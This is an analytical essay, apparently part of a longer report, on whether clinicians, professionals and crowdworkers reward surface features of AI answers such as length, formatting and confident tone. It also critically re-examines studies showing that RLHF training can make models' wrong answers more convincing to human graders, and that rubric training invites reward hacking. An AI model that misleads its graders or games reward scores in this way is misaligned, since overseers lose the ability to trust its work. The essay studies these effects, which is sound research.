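Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict the clinicians' votes from different sets of features. One set consisted of the accuracy and harmlessness scores. Another, which they call the surface signal, consisted of the answer's length and, where available, the clinician's ratings of its clarity and completeness. They scored each set's predictions using McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 for predictions no better than a coin toss and 1 for perfect ones.

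Accuracy and harmlessness reached 0.551, and the surface features reached 0.588. Because the baseline here is a coin toss, these numbers can be turned into the probability that the prediction typically gave to the answer the clinician chose:

typical probability = 0.5^(1 − pseudo-R²)

This comes to 73% for the safety scores and 75% for the surface features, which is a very small difference. (The "typical" probability is a geometric mean.)

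The two sets also overlap heavily. With all the features together, pseudo-R² was 0.731, far below the sum of the separate figures. Adding the surface features to the safety scores raised it by 0.180, and adding the safety scores to the surface features raised it by 0.143. Either set could account for the remaining 0.408, more than half of the total. So the answers that clinicians found clear and complete were mostly the ones they also found accurate and safe.

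Calling completeness a surface feature is also misleading, because an answer that recommends a drug without mentioning that pregnant patients must avoid it could hurt someone. Clarity matters for safety too if a tired doctor might misread a dose. Only length is purely superficial, and Elhassan and colleagues do not report how much of the preference it explained by itself. They do report that preferred answers were systematically longer, but that correlation cannot show bias on its own.

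They also split the results by specialty. Among the specialties they list, surface features accounted for between 54% (internal medicine) and 66% (urology) of the explained preference. They take this to confirm that expertise does not reduce the appeal of fluent answers, but the data can't show that because every grader was a clinician, with no lay group for comparison.

### Is the most preferred model less safe?

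Elhassan and colleagues report that clinicians' favourite model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more conservative model that ranked second in preference. The two models' preference scores were close, at 0.82 and 0.73, with overlapping confidence intervals. If those scores are on the usual logistic scale, clinicians would choose GPT-OSS over Gemini about 52% of the time. DeepSeek-Chat, which had the lowest failure rate at 5.0%, ranked third in preference.

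A preference ranking did not reliably identify the safest models either. Llama 3.3 had the second-lowest failure rate, at 6.8%, but came second to last in preference. Across the 12 models that the paper lists, the correlation between preference scores and harmlessness failure rates is about −0.06, or practically nothing. (The paper's own chart gives −0.61, which does not match the values in its table.)

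Even this lack of correlation is weak evidence about clinicians' judgment, because the models answered different cases. Suppose model X answers only questions about electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and is wrong half the time, while its rivals are wrong 80% of the time. Model Y answers only easy questions, which it and all its rivals get right. Clinicians who care only about safety would rank X above Y, although X fails far more often. MOOVE's cases vary this much in difficulty, with models failing on accuracy or harmlessness in 89.9% of their answers about electrocardiograms and 0.5% of those about endocrinology. Elhassan and colleagues warn against using their table to compare models directly.

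Elhassan and colleagues suggest correcting the ranking by reversing any vote in which the clinician gave the rejected answer a higher score for accuracy or harmlessness. In the 5,168 fully scored comparisons, this would reverse at most about 6% of votes. The correction is a reasonable precaution for errors that clinicians notice but vote for anyway, but it does nothing about errors they miss. They also recommend publishing failure rates next to the ranking, which seems more useful. A hospital could then see that a popular model fails in 18% of ratings, which it couldn't learn from a win rate.

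### Formatting in other expert votes

A smaller study, *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), measured formatting directly. In it, 357 clinicians asked their own medical questions and cast 1,571 votes, each comparing answers from two unnamed models. The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, and the others 3,804. But after the researchers adjusted for formatting and for which model had written each answer, length no longer had a statistically significant effect.

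Clinicians tended to favor answers with more bold text and fewer list items. If two answers were otherwise equally likely to win, one with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival would win about 65% of the time, and one with one standard deviation more list items would win about 40% of the time. These estimates are rough because bold text and lists often appear together, which makes their effects hard to separate. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 53% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 58%. This is consistent with length having no effect, but also with a modest preference for longer answers.

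Adjusting for the model could also hide some of the effect of length. If one model always writes long answers and clinicians prefer them for their length, their preference appears as an effect of the model.

The reasons clinicians gave help only a little in judging whether length swayed their votes. They explained 153 of their votes, and an AI model sorted the explanations into categories. About a third concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. A clinician who asks for detail may want more information or may just be impressed by a long answer. Some comments showed careful checking. For instance, one clinician rejected an answer because it described a feature that was not in the microscope image.

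The clinicians voted quickly, which could leave more room for appearance to matter. Two answers of typical length total well over 1,000 words and would take around five minutes to read in full. The median vote took 55 seconds, and only about one in ten took more than five and a half minutes, so most of the clinicians must have skimmed. Experts can skim well, as when a neurologist knows where to look for the mistake in an answer about seizures. But headings and bold text can still influence which parts experts read.

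Researchers can avoid part of the problem by removing the formatting before anyone votes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for *SciArena*, a platform where scientists compare AI answers to questions about research literature. They told the models to write plain text and used another model to make the formatting consistent. A reanalysis of the votes, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), found no significant effect of length. Length may have mattered less than in the medical studies because the formatting was gone, or because the tasks and voters were different.

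Citations can also make an answer look scholarly, and the evidence on their effect conflicts. In the SciArena votes, having one standard deviation more citations than its rival lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5%. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that evaluators of AI-written literature reviews consistently preferred those with more citations, and attributes this to a visual bias. But the losing review in its main example cited only five works, far too few by the paper's own account, so rejecting it was good judgment. SciArena gave both models the same 30 passages from papers, so the answer with fewer citations probably still had enough, which could explain why additional citations did not help there.

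### Files, layouts and rejected work in GDPval

The professionals in GDPval judged finished files, and layout is part of the work of producing those. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) lists win rates against human professionals by file type, taken from a chart in the GDPval paper. It does not say whether those rates include ties.

| Type of deliverable | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
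|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% | 22% |
| Excel spreadsheet | 45% | 36% |
| Other formats | 50% | 49% |

Claude won 46% of comparisons for PDFs and 48% for PowerPoint presentations. The Decoder suggests that attractive layouts probably influenced the graders, helping models do well in formatted files even when the content was no better.

However, Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain-text deliverables tend to come from different occupations and tasks than the other file types. The human work may also have been stronger for plain text, since professionals who deliver plain text may write for a living. Plain text was also fairly rare. PDFs, spreadsheets and "other" formats made up more than 80% of deliverables, which leaves fewer than 44 of the 220 tasks for plain text and PowerPoint combined.

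Comparing the two models within each file type avoids most of these problems, because both did the same tasks and were judged against the same human work. Claude trailed GPT-5 by 8 points in plain text but led by 9 points in spreadsheets, so something about producing files favoured Claude. Patwardhan and colleagues say that Claude stood out for aesthetics, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy, such as correct calculations. This fits the idea that graders rewarded appearance. But Claude's spreadsheets may also have been more useful. The two models also had different tools, and the researchers ran Claude through its consumer interface so that it could use a new file-creation feature.

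The graders' written justifications show that models often lost comparisons because of bad formatting. Patwardhan and colleagues grouped the justifications by the main reason for preferring the human's work. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not fully followed the instructions. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, even though it had the fewest problems with instructions and among the fewest accuracy errors.

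The formatting errors were problems of substance as well as style. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had what the researchers call egregious formatting errors. A consultant would have to repair such a file before sending it to a client. Each justification also received only one label, so a complaint about both a black square and a wrong total would count under only one heading.

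Patwardhan and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by prompting GPT-5 to convert its files into images and look for text that was cut off, overlapping or hard to read. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

The 5-point gain may not be due to better formatting alone, because the prompt also told GPT-5 to check its work for correctness, match each part of the deliverable to the instructions and avoid unnecessary words. In the same round of changes, the researchers had GPT-5 produce four versions of its work and another copy of GPT-5 pick the best. Any of these changes could have improved the substance. But if formatting alone had been holding GPT-5 back, one might expect a gain of more than 5 points from removing a defect that had affected over half of its PDFs.

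A better test would have experts compare two versions of the same spreadsheet, with identical figures and formulas but different layouts. If experts preferred the neater version 60% of the time, that would measure the appeal of layout but not show whether the preference was a bias, since a readable spreadsheet saves its user time. The clearest sign of bias would be experts missing more planted errors in the neater version.

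### What lay voters reward

There are much larger data sets of judgements by members of the public. On Compar:IA, a French government website, anyone can compare answers from two unnamed models. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes on French-language conversations. Nobody recorded the voters' professions, so their votes are not evidence about experts.

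The effects of style were widespread but individually small. After adjustment for the model and other style features, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text raised an answer's odds of winning by 11.0%, enough to move an even chance to 52.6%. The corresponding figures were 8.3% for length and 16.8% for a measure of varied vocabulary.

These small advantages can add up over many votes. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. Greater length raised an answer's odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter answers but only 6.3% among longer ones, as one would expect if short answers often leave something out and long ones rarely do.

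Bold text seemed to matter more for some subjects. It raised the odds of winning by 43.9% for questions about law and 36.0% for questions about health, compared with 22.3% overall under the same method. This may be because lay voters rely more on visible structure when they can't check the content, which is hard to do in law and health. If so, professionals should be less affected in their own fields. But Zilinskas and colleagues warn against reading much into the order of the subjects, because the estimates for the smaller subjects are imprecise.

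Bold text had a larger coefficient for MedArena's clinicians than for the French voters, but the coefficients do not show which group responded more strongly to it, because the two studies scaled the feature differently. Wu and colleagues measured the difference in bold text between the two answers relative to the total in both, while Zilinskas and colleagues used the raw difference.

Zilinskas and colleagues also checked whether removing the influence of style made the ranking more accurate, by comparing it with seven benchmarks of what the models can do. The adjusted ranking agreed slightly less well with all seven, whereas it should have agreed better if voters' taste for formatting were pure bias. On the broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703. None of the differences was statistically significant, and some models whose ranks changed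 most were missing from that index. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an adjusted ranking is the true one, because better models may simply organise their answers better.

Bold text raised the odds that voters preferred a response by 15.8% when they had asked one question, but by only 3.1% when they had asked more, after adjustment for the other features. Voters may rely less on appearance once they have seen how a model responds to follow-up questions. But they chose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend an experiment that varies the formatting of identical content, which would settle the question for lay voters and could work equally well with professionals.

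### Longer answers can seem more factual

A grader could prefer longer answers because they are thorough, or because length makes their claims seem more credible. The second reason would be more dangerous for an expert check. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined both possibilities in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using a data set from late 2023 in which 1,396 crowdworkers scored AI answers from 1 to 100.

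Of the features measured, length had the strongest association with the scores. Among answers to the same question, each standard deviation of extra length was associated with a score 5.56 points higher, after adjusting for the model and other features. The crowdworkers also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. They may have been right, since a longer answer can contain more information and nobody checked the facts. The answers were also very short by professional standards, with a median of 57 words, and another sentence often helps an answer of that length.

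Some of the preference was a matter of taste. Crowdworkers who asked for shorter answers in their comments on other conversations also gave less weight to length when scoring. But the qualities crowdworkers said were important to them, such as factuality or safety, did not help predict how much weight they gave to length. A developer who wants to know whether long memos impress lawyers will therefore learn little by asking them whether they care about accuracy, and would have to look at how they grade.

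### Confident tone

Confident wording is harder to study than length because it can be justified. A lawyer who knows that a deadline has passed should say so without hedging. Tone misleads a grader when it makes a claim seem more reliable than it is.

Chen and colleagues cite a study by Hosking and colleagues, which found that crowdworkers judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. Professionals may be harder to mislead, since they can compare a claim with what they know. But in some cases they may be easier to mislead, because their competent colleagues also write confident, technical prose.

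In the 2023 crowdworker data, phrases expressing caution had almost no association with scores (0.05 points per standard deviation), while refusals and disclaimers about being an AI were associated with scores 2.14 points lower. Lay people therefore disliked answers that declined to help but did not seem to mind caveats. These data show what they liked, not whether they could tell which confident claims were false.

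MOOVE offers some indirect evidence about clinicians. Elhassan and colleagues looked for answers that refused to help or referred the patient elsewhere, and found that these features explained almost none of the clinicians' votes (a pseudo-R² of 0.0002). They infer that clinicians were not biased against caution. But such answers made up only a few percent of the total in most breakdowns, so they could not have explained many votes even if clinicians strongly disliked them. The researchers also identified these answers with simple text rules, which would miss most differences in how confidently an answer states a diagnosis.

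The clinicians' scores for handling uncertainty are a little more informative. When they scored the two answers differently on this criterion, they preferred the higher-scoring one about 93% of the time. They evidently value appropriately expressed doubt when they notice it. But an overconfident answer does harm when the reader does not notice the overconfidence, and the clinicians' own scores cannot reveal those cases.

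A direct test would need work whose correctness the researchers already know. They could write each legal memo in a confident and a hedged version, with the same conclusions and citations, and randomly assign each lawyer one version to accept or reject. The test would need to include correct memos, because errors on wrong memos alone can't show whether tone makes lawyers better or worse judges. Suppose lawyers accepted 45% of wrong memos in the confident version and 30% in the hedged one. If they also accepted 95% of correct memos in the confident version and only 60% in the hedged one, the confident wording would have made them better overall at telling right from wrong. If they instead accepted 85% of correct memos in the confident version and 80% in the hedged one, it would have made them worse.

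## Does training on human approval teach models to mislead their graders?

Training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people who check them, but the best-known demonstration relied on an unusual training setup. In an experiment presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, Wen and colleagues found that graders approved more of a model's work after training, although the work was hardly more often correct. A re-examination presented at ICLR a year later showed that, on one of the two tasks, the model rarely had the information it needed to answer correctly. The training did make graders worse at catching errors, but it is much less clear how often ordinary training would do the same.

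### Two tasks and three training scores

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with settled answers. For reading comprehension, they used QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages of roughly 3,700 words. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined each correct answer. Wen and colleagues reduced the four options to two, the correct one and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. For programming, they used problems from APPS and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, 34 on average.

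Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) each. Llama 2 did the reading and DeepSeek-Coder the programming. After each model had learned to imitate example answers, the researchers used reinforcement learning to raise its score on one of three measures:

- In the task-specific reading setting, a reward model imitated 8,525 human ratings of arguments about such passages.
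- In the general reading setting, the reward model learned from 38,716 preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare two models' answers to their own prompts.
- In the programming setting, a program scored 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 if it did not.

The programming score therefore contains no human judgments. Wen and colleagues chose it after a pilot in which graders checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The score's correlation with graders' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation between different graders' verdicts (0.63) and higher than the correlation between true correctness and graders' verdicts (0.49).

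The reading graders were 35 freelancers from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. The programming graders were 10 students, mainly of computer science and electronic engineering. The researchers had hired 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, but let some go after a trial round for low accuracy, carelessness, cheating or blind agreement with the model. Reading graders had three minutes per answer, with the passage in front of them. Programming graders had ten minutes and could run the program on inputs of their choice. Graders didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, never saw the same question twice, and earned more for correct verdicts.

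### Where the extra approvals went

| Setting | Change in approval | Graders' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific score | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general score | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, reports that it fell by 1.8 points in the general reading setting.

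On the reading questions, the graders were wrong only slightly less than half the time before the model was trained on human approval. After training in the task-specific setting, they were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing.

The table also makes it possible to estimate which answers gained the extra approvals. If the share of correct work stays fixed at c, then

change in approval of correct work = (change in approval − change in error rate) / 2c

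change in approval of wrong work = (change in approval + change in error rate) / 2(1 − c)

Almost all of the additional approval went to incorrect work. About half of the reading answers and about 35% of the programs were correct. Given those shares, approval of wrong programs rose by about 22 points, while approval of correct ones did not change. In the general reading setting, approval rose by about 17 points for wrong answers and 2 points for correct ones. In the task-specific setting, it rose by about 22 points for wrong answers and fell by about 10 points for correct ones.

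These estimates differ slightly from the rise in the false positive rates because Wen and colleagues calculated those rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This restriction strengthens the reading experiment because each question has only two options, so a model that is wrong both times has chosen the same wrong option. Only its argument has changed, so differences in difficulty between questions can't explain why graders accepted 65% of these answers after training, compared with 41% before.

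The samples were fairly small, though. For each task, the researchers picked 200 questions that the model got right both times or wrong both times, and balanced the two groups. Each false positive rate is therefore probably based on around 100 wrong answers. If each answer received one verdict, the true rise in programming could easily be anywhere from 5 to 32 points, compared with the measured 18.

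### Were the graders just careless?

Wen and colleagues found no sign that graders put less effort into the trained model's work, which could have explained their extra mistakes. Readers used the full three minutes whether or not the work came from the trained model. Programmers spent 558 seconds on the trained model's programs and 540 on the others, and the tests they wrote for them were slightly more numerous and more varied.

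However, the time limit was too short for the readers to finish a typical passage, which takes about 15 minutes at 250 words a minute. They could only search it for relevant parts, and many of them must have relied on the model's argument to find them.

The error rate rose for 71% of graders in the task-specific reading setting, 76% in the general one and 90% (nine of the ten students) in programming, so a few unusually gullible people did not produce the result either. The average rise was statistically significant in all three settings, but only just in programming (p = 0.049).

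The graders also stated how confident they were. After the models were trained, readers accepted more wrong answers with full confidence, while the increase in wrong programs approved was mainly at 75% confidence. The programmers' ratings are hard to interpret because of how the researchers paid them. A correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%, while a wrong one earned $1 and $2 respectively. To earn the most on average, a programmer should have claimed full confidence whenever the chance of being right was above one in six, which is always the case for the likelier of two verdicts. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the ratings as probabilities.

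In the most informative check, the researchers trained the models directly on correctness for comparison, and graders judged their answers to 160 of the original questions. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or even fell, and the false positive rate went up much less than before. The effect therefore depends on flaws in the training score and not just on the use of reinforcement learning.

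On the reading task, part of the contrast may come from how the researchers counted verdicts. The model trained on correctness was not rewarded for arguing well, and its weak arguments led many graders to answer "not sure", which counted as withholding approval. This model's graders were more cautious, but not necessarily better at finding the right answer.

Training a model on correctness can also make its work harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI rewarded a model only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The model became more accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions harder to evaluate.

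### What made the wrong answers convincing

Wen and colleagues read the graders' explanations to see what had changed. On the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the argument might switch from defending one option to defending the other. After training, the evidence supported the chosen option, the argument was consistent, and its flaws were less obvious.

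The trained model's wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Graders who could not follow a program relied on their own tests, which the program tended to pass. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the grader's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test the grader tried.

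It is not very surprising that training produced programs that handle simple inputs and fail on complicated ones. The researchers had rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, and the graders then checked them with a handful of easy tests.

A model's errors can also become harder to catch overall without any single error becoming more deceptive. Suppose graders accept 10% of programs with glaring errors and 70% of programs with hidden ones. If half of a model's wrong programs have glaring errors, graders will accept 40% of the wrong programs (the false positive rate). If training cuts the share with glaring errors to 10%, the rate rises to 64%, even though graders are as good as before at finding each kind of error. A developer would see fewer glaring errors and could reasonably think the model had improved.

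The word "mislead" in the paper's title describes the effect on graders, and the experiment does not show that the model internally represented its answers as false. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was nearly perfect at recognising bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code, but not much better than guessing on programs from Wen and colleagues' own model. One possible reason is that their model's internal activity contained no sign of the errors.

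### What the models could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) present the main challenge to the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on ICLR's blog track. They had wanted to build on the work and started by rerunning its code for the general reading setting. As in the original, the training score rose while accuracy fell slightly, from about 52% to about 50%.

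But their trained models gave the same letter almost every time. Depending on the run, about 98% of the answers were A or about 98% were B. Even before any reinforcement learning, the model chose B 88.5% of the time. A model that always answers B will be right on about half of two-option questions without reading them.

Chandna and colleagues traced this to the inputs. The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but no part of the passage.

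This is like training a model to summarise the forty-page supply contract from earlier after showing it only the first four pages, with a scorer who has never seen the contract. The model can't learn to report clause 14 correctly, and the scorer can't penalise it for getting the clause wrong, so training can improve little except how plausible the summary sounds.

If the model could not have answered most of the questions anyway, the original finding that its accuracy barely changed shows very little about whether training favours persuading or answering correctly when both are possible. That finding had looked like evidence that the model had learned to persuade instead of learning to answer.

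In the comparison run, however, the reading model did become more accurate. If that run used the same shortened passages, the model must have learned from the minority of answerable questions or from patterns in how the wrong options were worded. In that case, the model could still learn to answer correctly, but doing so was much harder than it should have been.

A table in the appendix of Wen and colleagues' paper lists the task-specific reward model's inputs without the passage, so Chandna and colleagues are not quite right that the paper does not mention withholding it. But the table also leaves the passage out of the language model's inputs, even though that model saw part of it, so a reader could easily have assumed that the table was abbreviated.

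The programming setting had a milder version of this issue. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were too long and were cut off at the end. Programs were also limited to 384 tokens, which Chandna and colleagues suggest may have encouraged dense code. That would help explain why graders found the programs hard to read.

### Testing the re-examination

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the general reading setting. They gave both the model and the reward model the full passage. Llama 2 cannot take in more than 4,096 tokens, so they replaced it with the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering instead of answering first, and gave the reward model better instructions. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but again left out part of the passage.

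| Run | Model | Passage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, rerun | Llama 2 | Cut for the model, absent for the reward model | About 52% → about 50% |
| Repaired | Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Complete for both | 49% → 72% |
| Repaired, with the cuts restored | Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Cut for the model, absent for the reward model | Little better than chance |

In the repaired run, the training score and accuracy rose together, the reverse of the original result. The size of the gain is less certain. The published training curve runs from 36% to 70%, but guessing gives about 50%, so some early answers must have been incomplete. Chandna and colleagues report a temporary increase in unfinished answers at the start of training. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to finish an answer, but 72% is still far better than anything in the original setup.

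They attribute the model's reward hacking, meaning that it raised its score without doing the task better, entirely to the missing text. But in the third run they cut the text again and still found no reward hacking, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. Either the newer model or the new prompts must have made a difference, but they did not test these separately. Each run took about three days on eight expensive processors, and they had a tight academic budget.

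They also defined reward hacking more strictly than Wen and colleagues did, as a score that rises while accuracy falls. Wen and colleagues' hypothesis required only that the score rise without correctness improving. If the score rose in the third run while accuracy stayed near chance, that run would fit their hypothesis.

A more serious limitation is that nobody graded the repaired model's answers. Chandna and colleagues measured how often the model was right, while Wen and colleagues' main result concerns how often people accept its answers when it is wrong. Both rates can rise at once, and the re-examination can't rule that out. Suppose graders of the repaired model had the false positive rates from the original general setting. Before training, 51 of every 100 answers would be wrong, and graders would accept about 24 of those. After training, 28 would be wrong, and graders would accept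 about 20. Fewer errors would get through in total, but graders would catch only 30% of the errors instead of 53%.

The repaired run might also have gone bad with more training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems, using a much weaker AI model as the judge. Accuracy rose to about 73% and then declined, while the judge's scores kept rising. A run stopped before such a peak would show no sign of the later decline.

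Finally, the re-examination covers only one of the three settings. Chandna and colleagues argue that the task-specific reading setting must have the same flaw, and their argument is convincing because the reward model in that setting never saw the passages either. For the programming setting, they ran only some basic checks and did not retrain the model.

### Is a scorer without the facts realistic?

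According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were intentional. They argued that shortened texts are common in practice, and that a reward model with limited information imitates human graders who are too rushed to check a long document.

The point about hurried graders has some merit. The readers in Wen and colleagues' study had the passage on the screen, but they still misjudged about 41% to 43% of answers even before the model was trained on human approval. In practice, they were not much better informed than a reward model that could not see it. Most people who vote on public sites like Chatbot Arena also don't open the source documents.

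But the analogy is imperfect. The people whose ratings trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit. They did lack the full story, which the paper's first author cited as precedent for withholding it, but Chandna and colleagues point out that the raters had other sources of information. A hurried reader can also look up a suspicious quotation. If graders do this even occasionally, a model that invents quotations risks being penalised, whereas a reward model without the passage can never penalise it for this.

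The defence is weaker for the text withheld from the model being trained. Some shortening was unavoidable with Llama 2, but the model could have handled about eight times as much text as it was given. A developer who wants good contract summaries will normally give the model the whole contract. If a document is too long for the model, the summaries will be poor whatever score the developer trains on.

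Part of the disagreement is over whether the training was "standard". Wen and colleagues presented their result as misleading behaviour that appears under standard training, whereas researchers in earlier studies had provoked it on purpose. Chandna and colleagues think the missing information puts the experiment closer to those earlier studies. Nobody rewarded the model for deceiving people, so the result was unintended in that sense. But it is hard to call the setup standard when nearly nine in ten questions had no answer in the text.

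### How much of the result survives

The problems in the code do not affect the measurements of how human graders behaved. Freelancers with the full passage in front of them accepted many more wrong answers from the model after its training than before. The reading experiment therefore still shows that a model can become more convincing to human graders by training against an automatic score, without any contact with the graders. This was not obvious beforehand, because a model could just as well have learned tricks that work on a reward model but look absurd to a person.

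The reading experiment no longer supports an estimate of how strong the effect is in normal training. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and think the risk is plausible for future models. But they argue that the reported effects are probably much too large, and they are very likely right about the reading task.

The programming result is the most realistic of the three. About two thirds of the problem descriptions were complete, and the training score measured whether a program worked, at least on easy inputs. The score checked too little, which is also a common weakness of real graders. But this result also has the least data, with only ten graders and a p-value of 0.049.

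A replication with human graders and complete inputs would settle much of this, but no one seems to have published one as of December 2026. The closest later work is *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained chatbots to advise shoppers. The chatbot could always see each product's true specifications, but the shoppers could not, and they rated the advice before finding out whether the product met their needs. Ratings rose during training while the advice became less useful. This suggests that training can have this effect even when only the raters lack information. But another AI model played the shoppers during training, so the result does not show how strong the effect would be with feedback from real people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that training on feedback increased both misleading language and evaluators' satisfaction.

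### Would professionals with an hour do better?

Wen and colleagues did not vary their graders' skill or available time, and they list not varying skill as a limitation. GDPval's professionals spent over an hour on a typical comparison, about twenty times as long as the readers in Wen's study had and six times as long as the programmers had.

Extra time would probably have exposed many of the errors in this experiment. Anyone can check a quotation by searching the passage for it. An experienced programmer with an hour could test large and unusual inputs, where the trained model's programs tended to fail. Professionals may also reject work they can't follow, as METR's software maintainers did when they turned down AI-written fixes because the code quality was poor. The students couldn't reject a program on those grounds, because they were asked whether it was correct, not whether they would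 want to maintain it.

However, many professional graders spend far less than an hour. The attorneys in JudgmentBench took a median of under two minutes per comparison, and the clinicians in MedArena took 55 seconds. Wen and colleagues' freelancers had more time and, unlike the MedArena clinicians, had the source text beside the answer. They may be a reasonable stand-in for experts voting this quickly, and their results may even overstate how well those experts judge. Doctors have background knowledge of medicine, while the freelancers had none of the unfamiliar stories they read, but that knowledge helps less when the error concerns something in a particular patient's file.

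Better graders would also change what the model learns. If a developer trains on lawyers' verdicts, training stops rewarding invented quotations that a lawyer would look up but still rewards flaws that lawyers miss. Expert graders should therefore reduce the number of errors that get through, but they would not necessarily catch a stable share of the errors that remain.

To test this, researchers would need professionals who did not supply the training verdicts to grade work with errors the researchers already know about. Reliably detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 20% to 35% would take roughly 140 wrong pieces of work from the model before training and another 140 from after it. At an hour each, that is about 280 hours of grading, less than twice the 150 hours in Wen and colleagues' study. Collecting enough expert verdicts to train on would take much longer.

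## How does an expert check become something models exploit?

An expert check becomes exploitable when its verdicts help decide which outputs a model produces or which model a developer releases. Experts approve work partly for its quality and partly for appeal unrelated to quality, so any process that keeps the highest scorers selects for both. Training repeats this selection many thousands of times, whereas developers choose between finished models only occasionally. In recent experiments, training against medical rubrics raised the rubric score, but the answers did much worse on other criteria from physicians, though an AI judge applied those criteria. A check that developers keep out of training is far less exposed to this selection, but it can still fail if the training score misses the same flaws.

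### Four ways expert verdicts shape a model

Developers can train models on expert preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This training strongly optimizes outputs, but first for the score of a reward model that predicts the experts' preferences. Experts will still reject outputs that exploit only the reward model's errors. Their own check fails only if the outputs also exploit mistakes that the experts make.

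Developers can also train against rubrics that experts wrote or approved. *ClinAlign* (2026) tested this with doctor-verified rubrics on 7,034 medical questions and found that rubrics generated from general health principles worked about as well. An AI judge usually applies the rubric, so the experts' influence ends once the wording is settled. The model again has many chances to exploit flaws in the rubric. In each training run of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical rubrics, the judge scored about 154,000 answers (300 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt), and experts had no chance to object to any of them during training.

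Choosing among model versions by expert score applies much weaker pressure. If experts pick the best of four versions at each of five updates, they select one of 1,024 (4⁵) possible paths. That could steer a model towards a general trait, such as longer answers, but it provides far too little information to teach a detailed trick.

Finally, developers compete on published benchmarks that experts grade. One evaluation does little to push models towards what graders favour, because the developer gets only a single number. But the effect grows as many companies test many versions over several years and publicise the ones that do well. Developers also learn much more from written feedback than from a number. After GDPval's graders complained about GPT-5's formatting, for example, OpenAI's researchers wrote a new prompt for the model.

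If a benchmark's tasks and criteria are public, a developer can train on them or on close imitations, and the pressure to exploit the criteria becomes as strong as in rubric training. HealthBench may already have needed a correction. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* notes that evaluations of leading models on HealthBench now penalise longer answers, presumably because length had been an easy way to gain points.

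### Picking the best of sixteen

A simple model shows how selection mixes quality with appeal:

score = quality + appeal

Appeal here means anything that raises the score experts give without making the work better, such as neat headings on a summary that misstates the contract. Suppose quality and appeal are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 for quality and 0.5 for appeal. A developer produces 16 candidates, either outputs or whole models, and keeps the one with the highest score.

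Variances add, so the standard deviation of the score is √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the winner should score about 1.97 above an average candidate. Quality and appeal contribute to this gain in proportion to their variances:

appeal's share of the gain = appeal variance / (quality variance + appeal variance)

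Appeal's share is 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%. If the candidates become more uniform in quality, so that the standard deviation of quality shrinks to 0.3 while appeal varies as much as before, appeal's share rises to 0.25 / 0.34, or about 74%.

| | Quality varies a lot (SD 1) | Quality nearly uniform (SD 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain in score | 1.97 | 1.03 |
| Part that is quality | 1.58 | 0.27 |
| Part that is appeal | 0.39 | 0.76 |
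| Appeal's share | 20% | 74% |

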